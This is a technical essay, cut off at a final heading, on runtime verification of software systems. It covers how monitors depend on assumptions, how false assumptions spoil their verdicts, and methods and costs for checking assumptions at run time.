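# Checking a monitor's assumptions at run time and degrading its verdicts when they fail

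## What a monitor assumes and why a false assumption spoils its verdicts

Runtime verification checks a system against a written requirement while the system runs. A separate program, the monitor, reads the system's events and after each one returns a verdict on whether the run meets the requirement. The system may be a drone that must stay stable, a fleet of vehicles that must respect a common limit, or a data platform that must enforce a retention policy across its services. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts the method with model checking, which explores every behaviour of a model in advance. A monitor looks at only one execution, so it also works without a reliable model.

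Many monitors can reach a verdict only because their designers assumed something, such as that every message arrives, that the clock keeps ticking, or that a component that has stopped responding will not restart. If an assumption turns out to be false, the verdicts that depend on it are unreliable, but the monitor may well keep printing them in the same format, leaving its users no way to tell.

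### Traces, properties and three verdicts

A trace is the sequence of events or states that a run produces. Theorists usually treat it as infinite, since a server or a controller has no planned last step. At any moment the monitor has only a finite beginning of the trace, called a prefix. A property is a requirement, expressed as the set of traces that satisfy it.

Engineers often write properties in linear temporal logic, which adds temporal operators to "and", "or" and "not". "Always p" means that p holds at every position from now on. "Eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later position, with no limit on how late. "p until q" usually has a strong reading, which requires that q holds at some position and p holds at every position before it. The weaker operator "unless" also accepts a trace on which q never holds, provided p holds forever.

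Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, restate the standard rule for judging an infinite trace from a finite prefix: the verdict is true if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the property, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. "The bad state never occurs" is inconclusive until the bad state appears, then false. "A good state eventually occurs" is inconclusive until a good state appears, then true. "p until q" is inconclusive while only p's have occurred, and becomes true at the first q or false at a state with neither. Amjad and colleagues treat "inconclusive" as a missing answer, and it is best read that way in practice too, rather than as "probably fine".

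*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) starts from two postulates that most of the literature shares: a monitor bases its verdict on a finite prefix of the trace, and it never retracts that verdict. The paper also requires soundness, which means that a monitor must not accept a trace that violates the property or reject one that satisfies it. The three-valued rule meets all three requirements because it gives a verdict of true or false only when every possible continuation of the prefix would give the same answer, so no later event can change it.

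The drawback is that some properties never get a definite verdict. The textbook example is "every request is followed by an acknowledgement". After any prefix, the property will hold if the system emits only acknowledgements from then on and fail if it emits only requests, so the monitor always returns "inconclusive". Such cases are common. Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, cite an earlier experiment in which 44% of the formulas tested had some prefix after which no verdict could ever be reached. They respond by grading how badly a run violates a formula, which makes all of those formulas monitorable. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, replaces definite verdicts with a prediction and a confidence score. A third response keeps definite verdicts but has the monitor consider fewer possible futures.

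### Verdicts that hold only under an assumption

Formally, an assumption is a set of traces that the designer assumes will contain the run. Henzinger and Saraç (2020), in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, make one change to the three-valued rule. The monitor considers only continuations that stay within the assumption, whereas an assumption-free monitor considers every possible continuation. The verdict is true if all the continuations considered satisfy the property, and false if all of them violate it. This is a conditional verdict, guaranteed only as long as the assumption holds.

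A monitor's assumptions can come from knowledge of the monitored system, knowledge of its environment (for example, that in real time every trace contains infinitely many clock ticks), or another monitor's result. They can let the monitor reach a verdict earlier. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) gives an example in which the monitor cannot observe whether a certain event happened before time 20. The monitor can return "true" at time 16 if it uses an assumption, but has no conclusive verdict without it.

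Assumptions can also reduce the resources a monitor needs. Henzinger and Saraç construct counting properties that need k counters to monitor, and show that a suitable assumption reduces the number to k − ℓ. The assumption can itself be monitored with ℓ counters. Checking it therefore takes about as many counters as it saved, and I think that is the right expectation to start from.

A stronger assumption does not always help a monitor reach a verdict. Consider the property "a never occurs, and from some point on only c occurs". With no assumption, the first a makes the property false. If we assume that a never occurs, the monitor can never reach a verdict, because no finite prefix can settle whether only c occurs from some point on.

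### A late acknowledgement

Henzinger and Saraç use the request property to show how an assumption can make an otherwise unmonitorable property monitorable. The events are request, acknowledgement and other. They assume that if a request follows an earlier request with no acknowledgement in between, no acknowledgement will ever come again. This might be plausible for a server that answers each request before it takes the next, because a second request with no acknowledgement of the first would mean that the server has permanently failed.

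After one request, the verdict is inconclusive because the server may still acknowledge it. If a second request arrives before any acknowledgement, the assumption rules out all future acknowledgements. Every continuation it allows therefore violates the property, and the monitor returns "false". Without the assumption, the monitor could never reach a conclusive verdict.

Then an acknowledgement arrives.

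No trace that satisfies the assumption begins with request, request, acknowledgement, so this run shows that the assumption is false. The earlier "false" verdict depended entirely on that assumption, and the events alone never justified it. Both requests are now followed by an acknowledgement, but the system may still answer every later request or leave one unanswered. Without the assumption, the verdict is therefore inconclusive, as it was at every earlier step.

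The theory does not cover traces that violate the assumption. Bollig proves that a conclusive verdict is permanent, but only over continuations that the system model allows, and Henzinger and Saraç define verdicts only for prefixes that the assumption allows. Their rule would give contradictory verdicts on any other prefix, because no admissible continuation remains and so "all of them satisfy the property" and "all of them violate it" are both vacuously true. A monitor that latches its first conclusive verdict, here "false", will report it indefinitely. A monitor that also checks whether the trace follows the assumption, as *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) proposes, can instead return a fourth verdict, out-of-model.

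The example's printed formula, □(req → ((¬req) W (ack ∨ □¬ack))), with □ for "always" and W for "unless", appears to lack a "next" operator, so an implementation should follow the description in words instead. The part after the arrow applies at the position of the request itself, where "no request" is already false and the event is not an acknowledgement, so it can hold only if no acknowledgement ever follows. Starting the condition one position later makes the formula match the description. The paper's conclusion that the property becomes monitorable holds for both versions.

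### "If A then G"

Assume-guarantee contracts in software design have the same dependence. In the standard definition, which *Pacti* (2023) repeats, a contract is a pair of an assumption A and a guarantee G, and a component fulfils it by delivering G in every environment that meets A. Monitoring the pair as the single formula "if A then G" works poorly because the formula is trivially true once A fails. Mascle and colleagues give the example "if always a, then always b", which becomes true once a fails at a single position, whether or not b holds for the rest of the run.

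This problem arose early in work on synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from formulas. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) observes that the implication from assumption to guarantee treats a run that breaks the assumption as just as good as one that delivers the guarantee. A controller built to satisfy the implication may even force the environment to break the assumption. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) adds that an agent that does this loses its model of the world and may not have reached its goal either.

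A false assumption has a stranger effect on a monitor, which we can see by comparing three monitors on the same events. Let A be the assumption about repeated requests and P the request property.

| Events so far | P, under A | "If A then P", no assumption | P, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| request, request | false | inconclusive | inconclusive |
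| request, request, acknowledgement | out-of-model | true | inconclusive |

The monitor in the middle can never return "false", because whatever has happened so far, the sequence request, request, acknowledgement may still follow, which would violate A and make the implication true. Its only conclusive verdict is "true", which it returns at the event that violates the assumption. An operator reading its log therefore sees a favourable verdict just when the reasoning behind the contract no longer holds.

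*Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore adds a second clause to the contract, "if not A, then alarm". The developers verify "if A then G" before deployment, when the environment is still unknown, and a monitor checks A once the component is running in its real environment.

### Wrong, lucky and unnoticed

A false assumption can do harm in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

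The most obvious effect of a false assumption is a wrong verdict. In the earlier example, the monitor still reports its old verdict of "false" after the prefix request, request, acknowledgement. If the system then answers every later request, the trace satisfies the property and the monitor has rejected a correct run.

Suppose instead that the system stops answering for good a week later, with one request open. Now the trace does violate the property and "false" is correct, but only by luck. The monitor announced it a week before there was any ground for it, using a rule that the run had already refuted. A test that scores verdicts against final outcomes counts this as a success, so a good score on past runs is weaker evidence than it looks. (The reverse mistake is to read a refuted assumption as a violated property. In the real-time example above, an event can break the assumption while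 the run may still satisfy the property.)

An assumption can also fail without anyone noticing. Sokolsky and colleagues give the example of a small program that computes travel distance from a stream of GPS points, each on its own line with a time, a latitude and a longitude. The monitor runs inside the program and sees only the values that the input routines return. In one version, the routine reads line by line. If a supplier removes the line breaks, the program reads the first point, drops the rest and computes the wrong distance. The monitor raises no alarm because the first point is well formed. A second version reads number by number, so missing line breaks don't affect it. But an added altitude field shifts every later value into the wrong place and soon sets off a stream of alarms. The same broken assumption can therefore be harmless in one program and cause undetected errors in another.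 They note that a stronger check, such as a count of points at the end of the stream, would let the monitor detect the missing points.

The worst case is a monitor that reports no violation and complete evidence when the full trace contains a violation. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) calls this a silent false all-clear. The user cannot distinguish it from a correct report that the system is clean. The paper considers incidents that show only in events from at least two machines, and an adversary who can delay or drop messages but cannot forge them. Suppose that in one run a machine emits the last incriminating event and the adversary drops it, while in another run the machine emits nothing. The monitor receives the same events in both runs, so if it must answer "violation" or "no violation" by a deadline, it gives the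 same answer in both and is wrong in one. A monitor that must be both punctual and sound therefore needs to be allowed to answer "unknown". In the paper's experiments with a robot swarm, a coordinator that decided from whatever messages arrived produced three silent false all-clears, while the paper's own protocol produced none.

This result also applies to assumption-free monitors. Bollig lists complete observation among the usual conditions of classical monitoring. The monitor allows every continuation of the prefix but assumes that the prefix itself is complete. Lost messages undermine only the all-clear, which depends on having every relevant event. If the events that did arrive are together enough to establish the incident, they prove it however many others were lost.

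### The order of the work

Anyone designing or judging such checks should therefore start by listing the assumptions behind each verdict separately, including those about what the monitor receives. The next step is to sort the assumptions by whether a finite run can refute them. One late acknowledgement refuted the assumption about repeated requests, but no finite silence can refute "the clock will tick again". The designer then builds exact checks for the assumptions on which a finite run can give a definite answer, and indirect checks for the rest.

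Designers need to decide before deployment what each verdict becomes when a check fails, because a displayed "false" will stay on the screen unless the system is built to withdraw it. Finally, whatever relied on the verdict needs a simpler behaviour to fall back on, and that behaviour has to start early enough to prevent the harm.

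## Sorting assumptions by whether a finite run can refute them

A monitor can check four kinds of assumption exactly and with little overhead: limits on single values, limits on counts, rules about the order of events and, while the clock keeps running, deadlines. It cannot do this for assumptions about fairness, probabilities or what eventually happens, because a finite run almost never contradicts them. Assumptions that compare several runs or concern hidden state fall in between, and how well the monitor can check them depends largely on what it can record.

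### Refuting prefixes

A refuting prefix of an assumption is a finite trace whose every continuation violates the assumption. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, use the older name "bad prefix" for the same idea applied to a property. Every extension of a refuting prefix is also refuting, so a checker that raises an alarm at the first one never has to withdraw it. If we assume that the server never acknowledges anything again after a second unanswered request, the shortest refuting prefix is request, request, acknowledgement.

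Every violation of a safety assumption contains a refuting prefix, as it does for this server. A liveness assumption has no refuting prefix, because every finite run has some continuation that satisfies the assumption.

Many assumptions combine a part that a finite run can refute with a part that it cannot. Chen and colleagues describe a program that dispatches events to components. Each component registers for an event, receives notifications and may later unregister. One of their formulas requires that a registered component eventually receives a notification and does not unregister before then. Suppose a monitor assumes that this formula holds. A component that unregisters before it is notified refutes the assumption immediately. A component that registers and then waits forever, neither notified nor unregistering, also violates the formula, but no finite prefix of that run refutes it.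 Chen and colleagues rightly classify the formula as one whose violation a monitor can detect, but this means only that a monitor can detect some violations.

Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let A be the assumption, and let C be the set of all traces that contain no refuting prefix of A. C, which Amjad and colleagues call the safety closure, is the smallest safety property that contains A. Let L be the set of traces that are in A or outside C. Then A is the intersection of C and L, since any trace in both C and L must be in A.

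L is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in L. If the trace does not refute A, some continuation lies in A and therefore in L. If it does refute A, every continuation lies outside C and therefore in L.

In the dispatcher example, C is the rule that no component unregisters before its notification. The liveness part can be "every registered component eventually receives a notification", though the recipe gives a slightly larger set that works equally well. An exact checker for A raises its alarm at the refuting prefixes of A, which are also the refuting prefixes of C. It therefore checks only C and raises no alarm on any run that respects C but violates A.

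Checking a list of assumptions one at a time can miss even more. Suppose a monitor relies on "a crashed worker sends no more heartbeats" and "every worker sends heartbeats forever". A crash refutes neither assumption on its own, because the worker could stay silent, as the first requires, or resume its heartbeats, as the second requires. No continuation satisfies both, so the crash is a refuting prefix of the pair. If both assumptions were safety properties, separate checks might raise the alarm late but would still raise it, because every continuation would violate one of them and so eventually contain its refuting prefix. If the list includes a liveness assumption, the alarm may never come, so designers should look for refuting prefixes of the whole list.

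### What to ask of a checker

Soundness alone does not make a checker very useful. Aceto and colleagues point out that every property has a sound monitor if the monitor need not reach verdicts, since a monitor that never gives a verdict never gives a false one. A checker is more useful if it is also violation-complete, which means that it rejects every trace that violates the property. Safety assumptions are the only kind for which a checker can be both sound and violation-complete.

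Even then, an alarm shows that the run violates the assumption however it continues, while silence after a thousand events shows only that some continuation of those events would still satisfy it. The exceptions are assumptions that a finite run can confirm. For example, the checker can tell whether "The first event is a login" is true after one event, and can stop there. Chen and colleagues build on this by computing which verdicts a monitor can still reach from each of its states, so that a program can delete a monitor that can no longer reach any.

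### Limits on values and order

A range or type limit applies to each event separately, for example "the speed lies between 0 and 60 metres per second". The checker compares each value with stored bounds and needs no past values. It raises an alarm exactly when a recorded value breaks the limit, so the absence of an alarm proves that every value so far has satisfied the limit, but not that the values are correct. If a sensor switches from metres per second to kilometres per hour, a car at 50 km/h produces a reading of 50, which is still within range.

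Ordering rules need some memory, but usually a fixed amount. The assumption about unanswered requests takes four states: no open request, one open request, a second request after an unanswered one, and refuted. Two bits hold the state, and each event takes one table lookup. Building the state machine before deployment can take far more memory. According to Chen and colleagues, the general procedure for turning a temporal-logic formula into such a machine needs space doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A rule that can be written directly as a small state machine doesn't need this procedure.

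Memory also grows when a rule applies separately to many objects. The dispatcher needs a copy of the state machine for each component-event pair. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the complexity of this kind of monitoring to the number of copies.

### Counting limits and the price of a saved counter

A limit with a fixed ceiling, such as "at most five retries", still needs only finitely many states. A comparison between two counts that can both grow needs an integer counter, whose length in bits grows with the logarithm of the number of events. Each event requires one addition or subtraction and one test. An alarm or a silence proves the same thing as it does for an ordering rule.

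Henzinger and Saraç's result on saving ℓ of k counters uses a chain of such comparisons. For example, a specification might require that payments never outnumber invoices and invoices never outnumber orders. The monitor keeps one counter for invoices minus payments and another for orders minus invoices, and returns "false" when either falls below zero. In general, a chain of k comparisons takes k counters.

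If we assume that payments never outnumber invoices, the monitor can drop the payments counter. But if the events are order, invoice, payment, payment, the property has failed, while the remaining counter is at zero and the monitor reports nothing wrong. A checker for the assumption would catch this, but it needs the counter we dropped, so we would save nothing.

The pair also catches the same runs as the original monitor, because the assumption in this construction is part of the property, and any run that refutes the assumption therefore violates the property. If ℓ equals k, the monitor needs no counters because the assumption covers everything the monitor was supposed to check.

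The assumption yields a net saving when something else already establishes it, such as a database constraint or another monitor that has to run anyway. A cruder assumption can also yield one. If we assume that no payments occur during the current phase, the monitor can again drop the payments counter, and the checker only has to detect a payment event, which takes no counter. So checking an assumption does not always take as much memory as the assumption saves. However, "no payments" is a stronger claim than "no more payments than invoices" and will fail more often.

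### Deadlines

A finite run refutes "Every request gets an answer within five seconds" if it contains a request, no answer, and then an event time-stamped more than five seconds after the request. If the monitor's code runs only when the server sends something, and the server stops sending, the monitor never sees such an event and doesn't report the missed deadline. A deadline check therefore needs its own timer. In Henzinger and Saraç's terms, a deadline is a safety property relative to the assumption that time keeps advancing, which is itself a liveness assumption.

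The checker raises an alarm only when a deadline has passed without a recorded answer. If it has raised no alarm, the system has met every deadline that has expired, but requests whose time is still running could still miss theirs. If one answer settles all open requests, the checker stores only the time of the oldest. If each answer names its request, the checker stores one entry per open request. When all requests have the same time limit, the entries expire in order of arrival, so a queue with an index keeps the work per event roughly constant.

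### "Eventually" and fairness

An exact checker can never raise an alarm for "replica 7 eventually rejoins the cluster", but it can confirm the assumption when the replica rejoins. For "the link works infinitely often", a typical fairness assumption, a finite run can neither refute nor confirm it.

An assumption that something eventually happens is easier to refute when the run ends. If a batch job emits an end marker that nothing can follow, a file still open at the marker refutes "the job eventually closes every file". Designers should use such a marker where one exists. Servers and controllers that never finish have no such marker, but there are two workarounds.

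The usual substitute for an "eventually" assumption is a deadline, such as replacing "the replica eventually rejoins" with "the replica rejoins within 60 seconds". The deadline is a stronger assumption, so fewer runs satisfy it. If the replica rejoins after 75 seconds, the run refutes the deadline but satisfies the original assumption. An alarm at the deadline therefore does not establish whether the replica eventually rejoins, however long the deadline is.

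If the monitor used the 60-second limit to reach its verdict, a missed deadline means the verdict is no longer justified. If the verdict needed only "eventually", it is as justified as before, and the missed deadline is just a warning. A designer can choose to assume the deadline throughout. Every verdict that follows from "eventually" also follows from this stronger assumption, so on any run that has kept the deadline so far, the monitor loses no verdicts and gains an assumption it can check. But slow, healthy runs then count as departures from the model.

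### A score that converges

The other workaround gives up on a verdict and returns a number. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, consider a controller whose environment may stop cooperating, such as a cleaning robot in a flat where every door is supposed to open infinitely often. For each assumption of the form "S occurs infinitely often", their monitor stores a score w, which starts at 1, and a decay rate α, which starts at some chosen α₀ between 0 and 1. A constant λ, also between 0 and 1, controls how fast the decay rate shrinks. The update rule has two cases:

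- If S occurs, set w to 1 and multiply α by λ.
- If S does not occur, multiply w by 1 − α.

After k occurrences of S followed by j steps without one, the score is (1 − λᵏα₀)ʲ. If S never occurs again, k stays fixed and the score shrinks towards 0. If S keeps occurring and the gaps never exceed some number n, the score never falls below (1 − λᵏα₀)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as k grows. The monitor can compute the score without n. Krishna and colleagues prove that, as long as such an n exists, the score converges to 1 if S occurs infinitely often and to 0 if it does not.

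No finite run can refute the condition either, because S may occur at regular intervals from now on, however long the gaps have been. The proof therefore replaces one liveness assumption with another, and the monitor's verdicts can be wrong if the second one fails. For example, if S occurs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it occurs infinitely often, but with λ = 0.9 the score falls closer to 0 before each new occurrence and never settles.

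The same example shows a slip in an appendix, where Krishna and colleagues extend the theorem to gaps that grow more slowly than exponentially. Their definition measures that growth against elapsed time, but their proof uses the number of occurrences. In the example, each gap is only as long as the time already elapsed, so the run satisfies the definition, yet the score fails to converge. The extension holds if the definition also uses the number of occurrences.

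Convergence also does not guarantee that the score is accurate at any particular moment, because every prefix has one continuation in which S recurs regularly and another in which it never occurs again, and the score at the end of the prefix is the same for both. Krishna and colleagues call the score a likelihood, but it is not a probability that the assumption holds, since the theorem involves no distribution over runs.

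Some arithmetic with the parameters from their experiments, α₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, shows how large the errors can be. If S occurs every 20 steps, the score just before the eleventh occurrence is about 0.03, although the assumption is true. Just before the fifty-first it is about 0.95. The opposite error grows with a good record:

| Occurrences of S before it stops for good | Steps until the score falls below one half |
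|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 50 | 269 |
| 100 | about 52,000 |

Failure therefore takes longest to show in a component that has worked reliably for a long time. Rounding makes this worse because, in double-precision arithmetic, 1 − α rounds to exactly 1 after about 350 occurrences, after which the score cannot fall. Krishna and colleagues clip scores that round to 0 or 1, but this does not restore the decay. An implementation could postpone the problem by storing the logarithm of the score instead.

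Raising an alarm when the score drops below a threshold in effect sets a deadline that lengthens with every occurrence of S, but the alarm does not refute the assumption. The score makes more sense as a way to rank alternatives, and Krishna and colleagues use it to choose among strategies prepared in advance.

### Probabilities, several runs and hidden state

Suppose we assume that a network loses each message independently with probability 1%. Twenty losses in a row then have probability 10⁻⁴⁰, which is an excellent reason to drop the assumption but doesn't refute it, because the run is still possible. Only an event with probability zero refutes a distribution over finitely many kinds of event. For example, a duplicate message is a refuting prefix if the model contains no duplicates. In other cases, an alarm shows only that the observations would be rare if the assumption were true, and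 it needs a statistical test with a stated error rate.

Some assumptions compare runs. For example, no single run with one input and one output can refute "the same input always produces the same output", but two finite runs can if the monitor has kept the earlier result. The memory then grows with the number of different inputs, and each new result requires one lookup. If the same input arrives twice within one long run, the claim becomes an ordinary safety assumption about that run and needs the same storage.

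Other comparisons between runs cannot be refuted by any finite number of recorded runs. For example, a privacy argument may assume that for every run there is another possible run with the same public events and a different secret. A matching run may be possible even if none has been recorded. Recording many matched pairs does little to confirm the assumption either, because the pairs cover only the recorded runs.

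To check a claim about hidden state, a monitor needs a model that links the state to something it can observe. Suppose the claim is "the pump is running" and the monitor receives only flow readings. The readings refute the claim if no hidden history that satisfies it could have produced them. Which histories could produce which readings is a further assumption, so zero flow refutes "the pump is running and the pipe is clear" without showing which part is false. If the readings don't refute the claim, they show only that at least one permitted history fits them.

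When the model has finitely many hidden states, an exact checker can track the set of states consistent with the readings so far and raise an alarm when the set becomes empty. Storing this set takes one bit per hidden state, and the work per event grows with the number of transitions between states. No checker can test a claim about hidden states that has no observable consequences.

### Assumptions made to order

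Henzinger and Saraç prove that for every property they can construct three assumptions, each of which makes the property monitorable. However, it matters whether anyone could find out that the constructed assumption is false.

One construction excludes every run that violates the property but has no finite prefix that refutes it. Every remaining violation can then be detected after finitely many steps. The resulting assumption is the property's liveness part L from the decomposition above, so no finite run can refute it. Excluding every run that satisfies the property but has no finite prefix that confirms it also produces a liveness assumption.

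We can apply both constructions to the property "every request is followed by an acknowledgement". No violation of this property has a refuting prefix, so the construction that targets violations excludes them all. Its assumption is then the property itself, and its monitor returns "true" before the first event. No satisfying run has a confirming prefix, so the mirror-image construction excludes all satisfying runs, and its monitor returns "false" before the first event. The two monitors contradict each other on every run, yet each is correct under its own assumption, and no finite run can show which assumption is false. Henzinger and Saraç acknowledge this limitation and show the same result for the property "a occurs infinitely often".

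Their remaining construction gives a co-safety assumption, so every run that satisfies it has a finite prefix that confirms it. Such an assumption may also have refuting prefixes. Chen and colleagues, following earlier work, call a prefix ugly if no finite extension of it can settle the property. Amjad and colleagues prove that a prefix is ugly exactly when all its infinite continuations belong to the property's boundary, the set of runs that no finite prefix decides. The construction removes the interior of that boundary and the interior's limit points. The boundary contains its own limit points, so every removed run lies in the boundary, and the assumption's refuting prefixes are exactly the property's ugly prefixes.

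An alarm from this checker therefore means that an assumption-free monitor for the property can no longer reach a verdict. The monitor can then be switched off, but the alarm doesn't indicate whether the property holds. For the request property, even the empty prefix is ugly, so the constructed assumption allows no runs.

A more favourable example in the paper has the events request, acknowledgement, reboot and other. The property requires that a reboot occurs and that either every request gets an acknowledgement or a request occurs with no acknowledgement before it. The constructed assumption is the second of these alternatives. An acknowledgement before any request refutes it, and a request before any acknowledgement confirms it. A run with neither event also violates the assumption, but no finite prefix can show this.

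If the run begins with a reboot, a monitor that uses the assumption can return "true" immediately. If an acknowledgement comes next, the run has refuted the assumption, and the property depends on whether the system answers every later request, which no monitor can determine. If a request comes next, the run has confirmed the assumption and "true" holds unconditionally. An assumption-free monitor also returns "true" at that request, so the assumption only provided an earlier answer that might have been wrong. With any co-safety assumption, the designer can choose between the early answer and waiting for confirmation, and waiting seems better where the delay is tolerable.

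### The classes side by side

The table gives the cost of checking the assumption alone, once someone has built the checker.

| Assumption | What an alarm proves | What silence proves | Memory | Time per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range or type limit: speed between 0 and 60 m/s | A recorded value broke the limit | Every recorded value so far respected it | The limits | Constant |
| Ordering rule: no unregistering before a notification | The run broke the rule | The run has not broken it yet | One state, or one per object | One table lookup per affected object |
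| Counting limit: no more payments than invoices | The run exceeded the limit | The run has not exceeded it yet | One counter per comparison | Constant |
| Deadline: an answer within five seconds | A deadline passed with no recorded answer | The system met every expired deadline | One time stamp, or one entry per open request | Roughly constant, plus a timer |
| "Eventually" or fairness: the link works infinitely often | No exact alarm exists; a deadline or score alarm does not refute the assumption | Nothing about whether the assumption holds | As for a deadline, or two numbers for the score | Constant for the score |
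| Probability: 1% of messages lost | The observations would be rare under the assumption; only an impossible event refutes it | The test found nothing unusual enough | A few running totals for simple tests | Constant for simple tests |
| Comparison of runs: same input, same output | Two recorded runs disagree | No recorded runs disagree | Results of earlier runs | One lookup |
| Hidden state: the pump is running | The claim or the model behind the readings is false | Some permitted hidden history fits the readings | One bit per hidden state | Grows with the number of hidden transitions |

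## Building an exact checker for a logical assumption

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta's 2019 paper *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* shows how a monitor that tracks the possible hidden states can check an assumption and monitor a property at the same time. In assumption-based runtime verification, the monitor keeps two sets of possible states, one for runs that satisfy the property and one for runs that violate it. The verdict depends only on which sets are empty.

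### Two sets of possible states

The designer writes the assumption as a transition system, which consists of variables, a condition on the first state, a rule for which states may follow each state, and sometimes a list of conditions that must each hold infinitely often. The assumption can be a detailed model of the monitored system or a single constraint, and the monitor does not have to observe every variable in it.

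A program then translates the property into a second transition system. Whether "p until q" holds now can depend on the future, so the translation adds a true-or-false variable x to record a guess about whether the formula will hold from the next position on. The formula holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and x is true. At the next state, the formula must hold if x was true and fail if x was false. A further condition excludes runs on which p and x stay true forever but q never becomes true.

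The negation of the property gets the same variables and the same rule for successive states. The only difference is that the formula must fail at the first state. The monitor then works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, a program combines the assumption with each of the two translations and deletes every state from which no allowed infinite run can continue.
2. At the first event, the monitor fills each set with the initial states that match the observation.
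3. At each later event, it replaces the states in each set with their possible successors and keeps only those that match the new observation and survived the first step.
4. It returns "inconclusive" if both sets contain states, "true" if only the set for satisfying runs does, "false" if only the set for violating runs does, and "out-of-model" if both are empty.

Cimatti and colleagues call each set a belief state. "Belief set" is clearer, because each one usually contains several states.

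### A run that ends out-of-model

In their worked example, the monitor checks "p until q" under the assumption that exactly one of p and q holds at each step. The table shows both belief sets over five events.

| Event | States left for satisfying runs | States left for violating runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | p, with x true | p, with x false | inconclusive |
| p | p, with x true | p, with x false | inconclusive |
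| q | q, with x true or false | none | true |
| q | q, with x true or false | none | true |
| p and q together | none | none | out-of-model |

At the first q, every state in the right-hand set has x false, so "p until q" would have to fail at the new state. It cannot fail where q holds, so the set becomes empty. The last event empties the other set because the assumption allows no state where p and q both hold. An empty set has no successors, so the monitor returns "out-of-model" from then on. According to the paper, a reset (a signal to start evaluating the property afresh from the current event) would end this, but its algorithm builds the new sets from the union of the old ones, which is empty.

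The assumption printed in the example constrains only successor states, so a run that starts with both p and q true is not flagged and gets the verdict "true". Anyone who copies the example should also add the constraint to the condition on the first state.

The "true" in the third row did not depend on the assumption either, since a monitor without the assumption returns the same verdict at the same event and never has to withdraw it. The belief sets show that the assumption has failed, but not which earlier verdicts depended on it.

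### Checking the assumption alone

A designer who only wants to know whether the run still fits the assumption can monitor the property "true", which every run satisfies. The belief set for its negation is therefore empty from the start. The monitor returns "true" while the other belief set contains a state, and "out-of-model" once that set is empty. This "true" means only that the observations so far do not contradict the assumption, so "not refuted" would be a better label on an operator's screen.

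A separate checker detects the failure at the same event as the full monitor, because whether an allowed run fits the observations does not depend on the property. A separate checker saves work when several monitors rely on the same assumption, since they can all share it, and it can be used with monitors built with other tools.

### What an out-of-model verdict proves

If the system satisfies the assumption and every observation is true of the state it describes, the actual run is one of the allowed runs that fit the observations. Its current state is then in one of the belief sets, so they cannot both be empty. An out-of-model verdict therefore proves that the assumption or an observation is false. The verdict comes as early as the observations permit, because the first construction step removed the states from which no allowed run can continue.

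Observations may be vague as long as they are true. Cimatti and colleagues represent each one as a formula, so the monitor can accept "p holds, q unknown" or even an observation that gives no information about a step. If a sensor value is uncertain, the interface should therefore pass on "unknown" instead of a best guess. Losing an event, however, causes the monitor to match every later observation to the wrong step.

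The absence of an alarm proves much less, even when every observation is accurate. One reason is that no observation can contradict some assumptions, such as the assumption that q holds infinitely often. If we add this assumption to the example, every allowed run satisfies "p until q", because q must come eventually and only p can come before it. The program uses the assumption to delete states when it builds the monitor. This leaves the set for violating runs empty before the first event, so the monitor returns "true" immediately. If the system then emits p forever, it violates both the property and the assumption, but the verdict stays "true" because a q could still follow any number of p's.

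Partial observation causes the other kind of miss. Suppose the monitor can observe only p, and the assumption is again that exactly one of p and q holds. An event with both looks like p alone, and an event with neither looks like q alone. No run can produce an alarm, because every sequence of observations fits some allowed run. The monitor still uses the assumption to infer q whenever p is absent. After an event with p alone and then an event with neither, it returns "true" for "p until q", although that property has just failed.

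### What it costs

Tian (2022), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, shows that monitoring under an assumption is in general as hard as model checking. Before the first event, the monitor returns "true" if at least one run is allowed and every allowed run satisfies the property, and deciding whether every allowed run does so is the model-checking problem. Conversely, two calls to a model checker are enough to compute any verdict. One checks whether all allowed runs that fit the observations satisfy the property, and the other checks whether they all violate it. Both answers are "yes" only if no such run exists, which is the out-of-model case.

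When every variable has finitely many values, most of this work can happen before deployment. The work per event then depends on the size of the assumption and the property, but not on the number of earlier events. Memory stays bounded too, though it can still be large. Thirty Boolean variables allow about a billion states, and storing one bit per state takes 128 mebibytes. The implementation instead stores the sets as binary decision diagrams, a compressed form of Boolean formulas that is often, but not always, far smaller.

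The designer can also compute all reachable pairs of belief sets in advance and number them. The monitor then becomes an ordinary state machine that needs one table lookup per event. For the property "p never occurs" under the assumption "p occurs at most once", this machine has six states, including those needed for resets. In the worst case, the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of states in the combined system.

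Vague inputs also enlarge the table. With n Boolean observables, there are 2ⁿ complete observations, and an input can be any set of them. Tian therefore suggests restricting the input for generated code so that each observable is true, false or unknown. Five observables then have 243 possible inputs instead of about four billion. The restricted input cannot express "one of p and q holds, but it is not clear which". The interface has to report both as unknown, so the monitor may miss a violation that the fuller observation would have revealed.

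*NuRV*, a tool from Fondazione Bruno Kessler that extends the model checker nuXmv, implements all this. It generates stand-alone finite-state monitors in C, C++, Java, Python and several other languages. Cimatti and colleagues report that its Java monitors ran two to five times as fast as those of an older tool, RV-Monitor, and took about a two-hundredth of the time to generate. They say the comparison used the baseline implementation, without assumptions or resets, so it does not measure the overhead of adding an assumption.

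### How much an assumption helped

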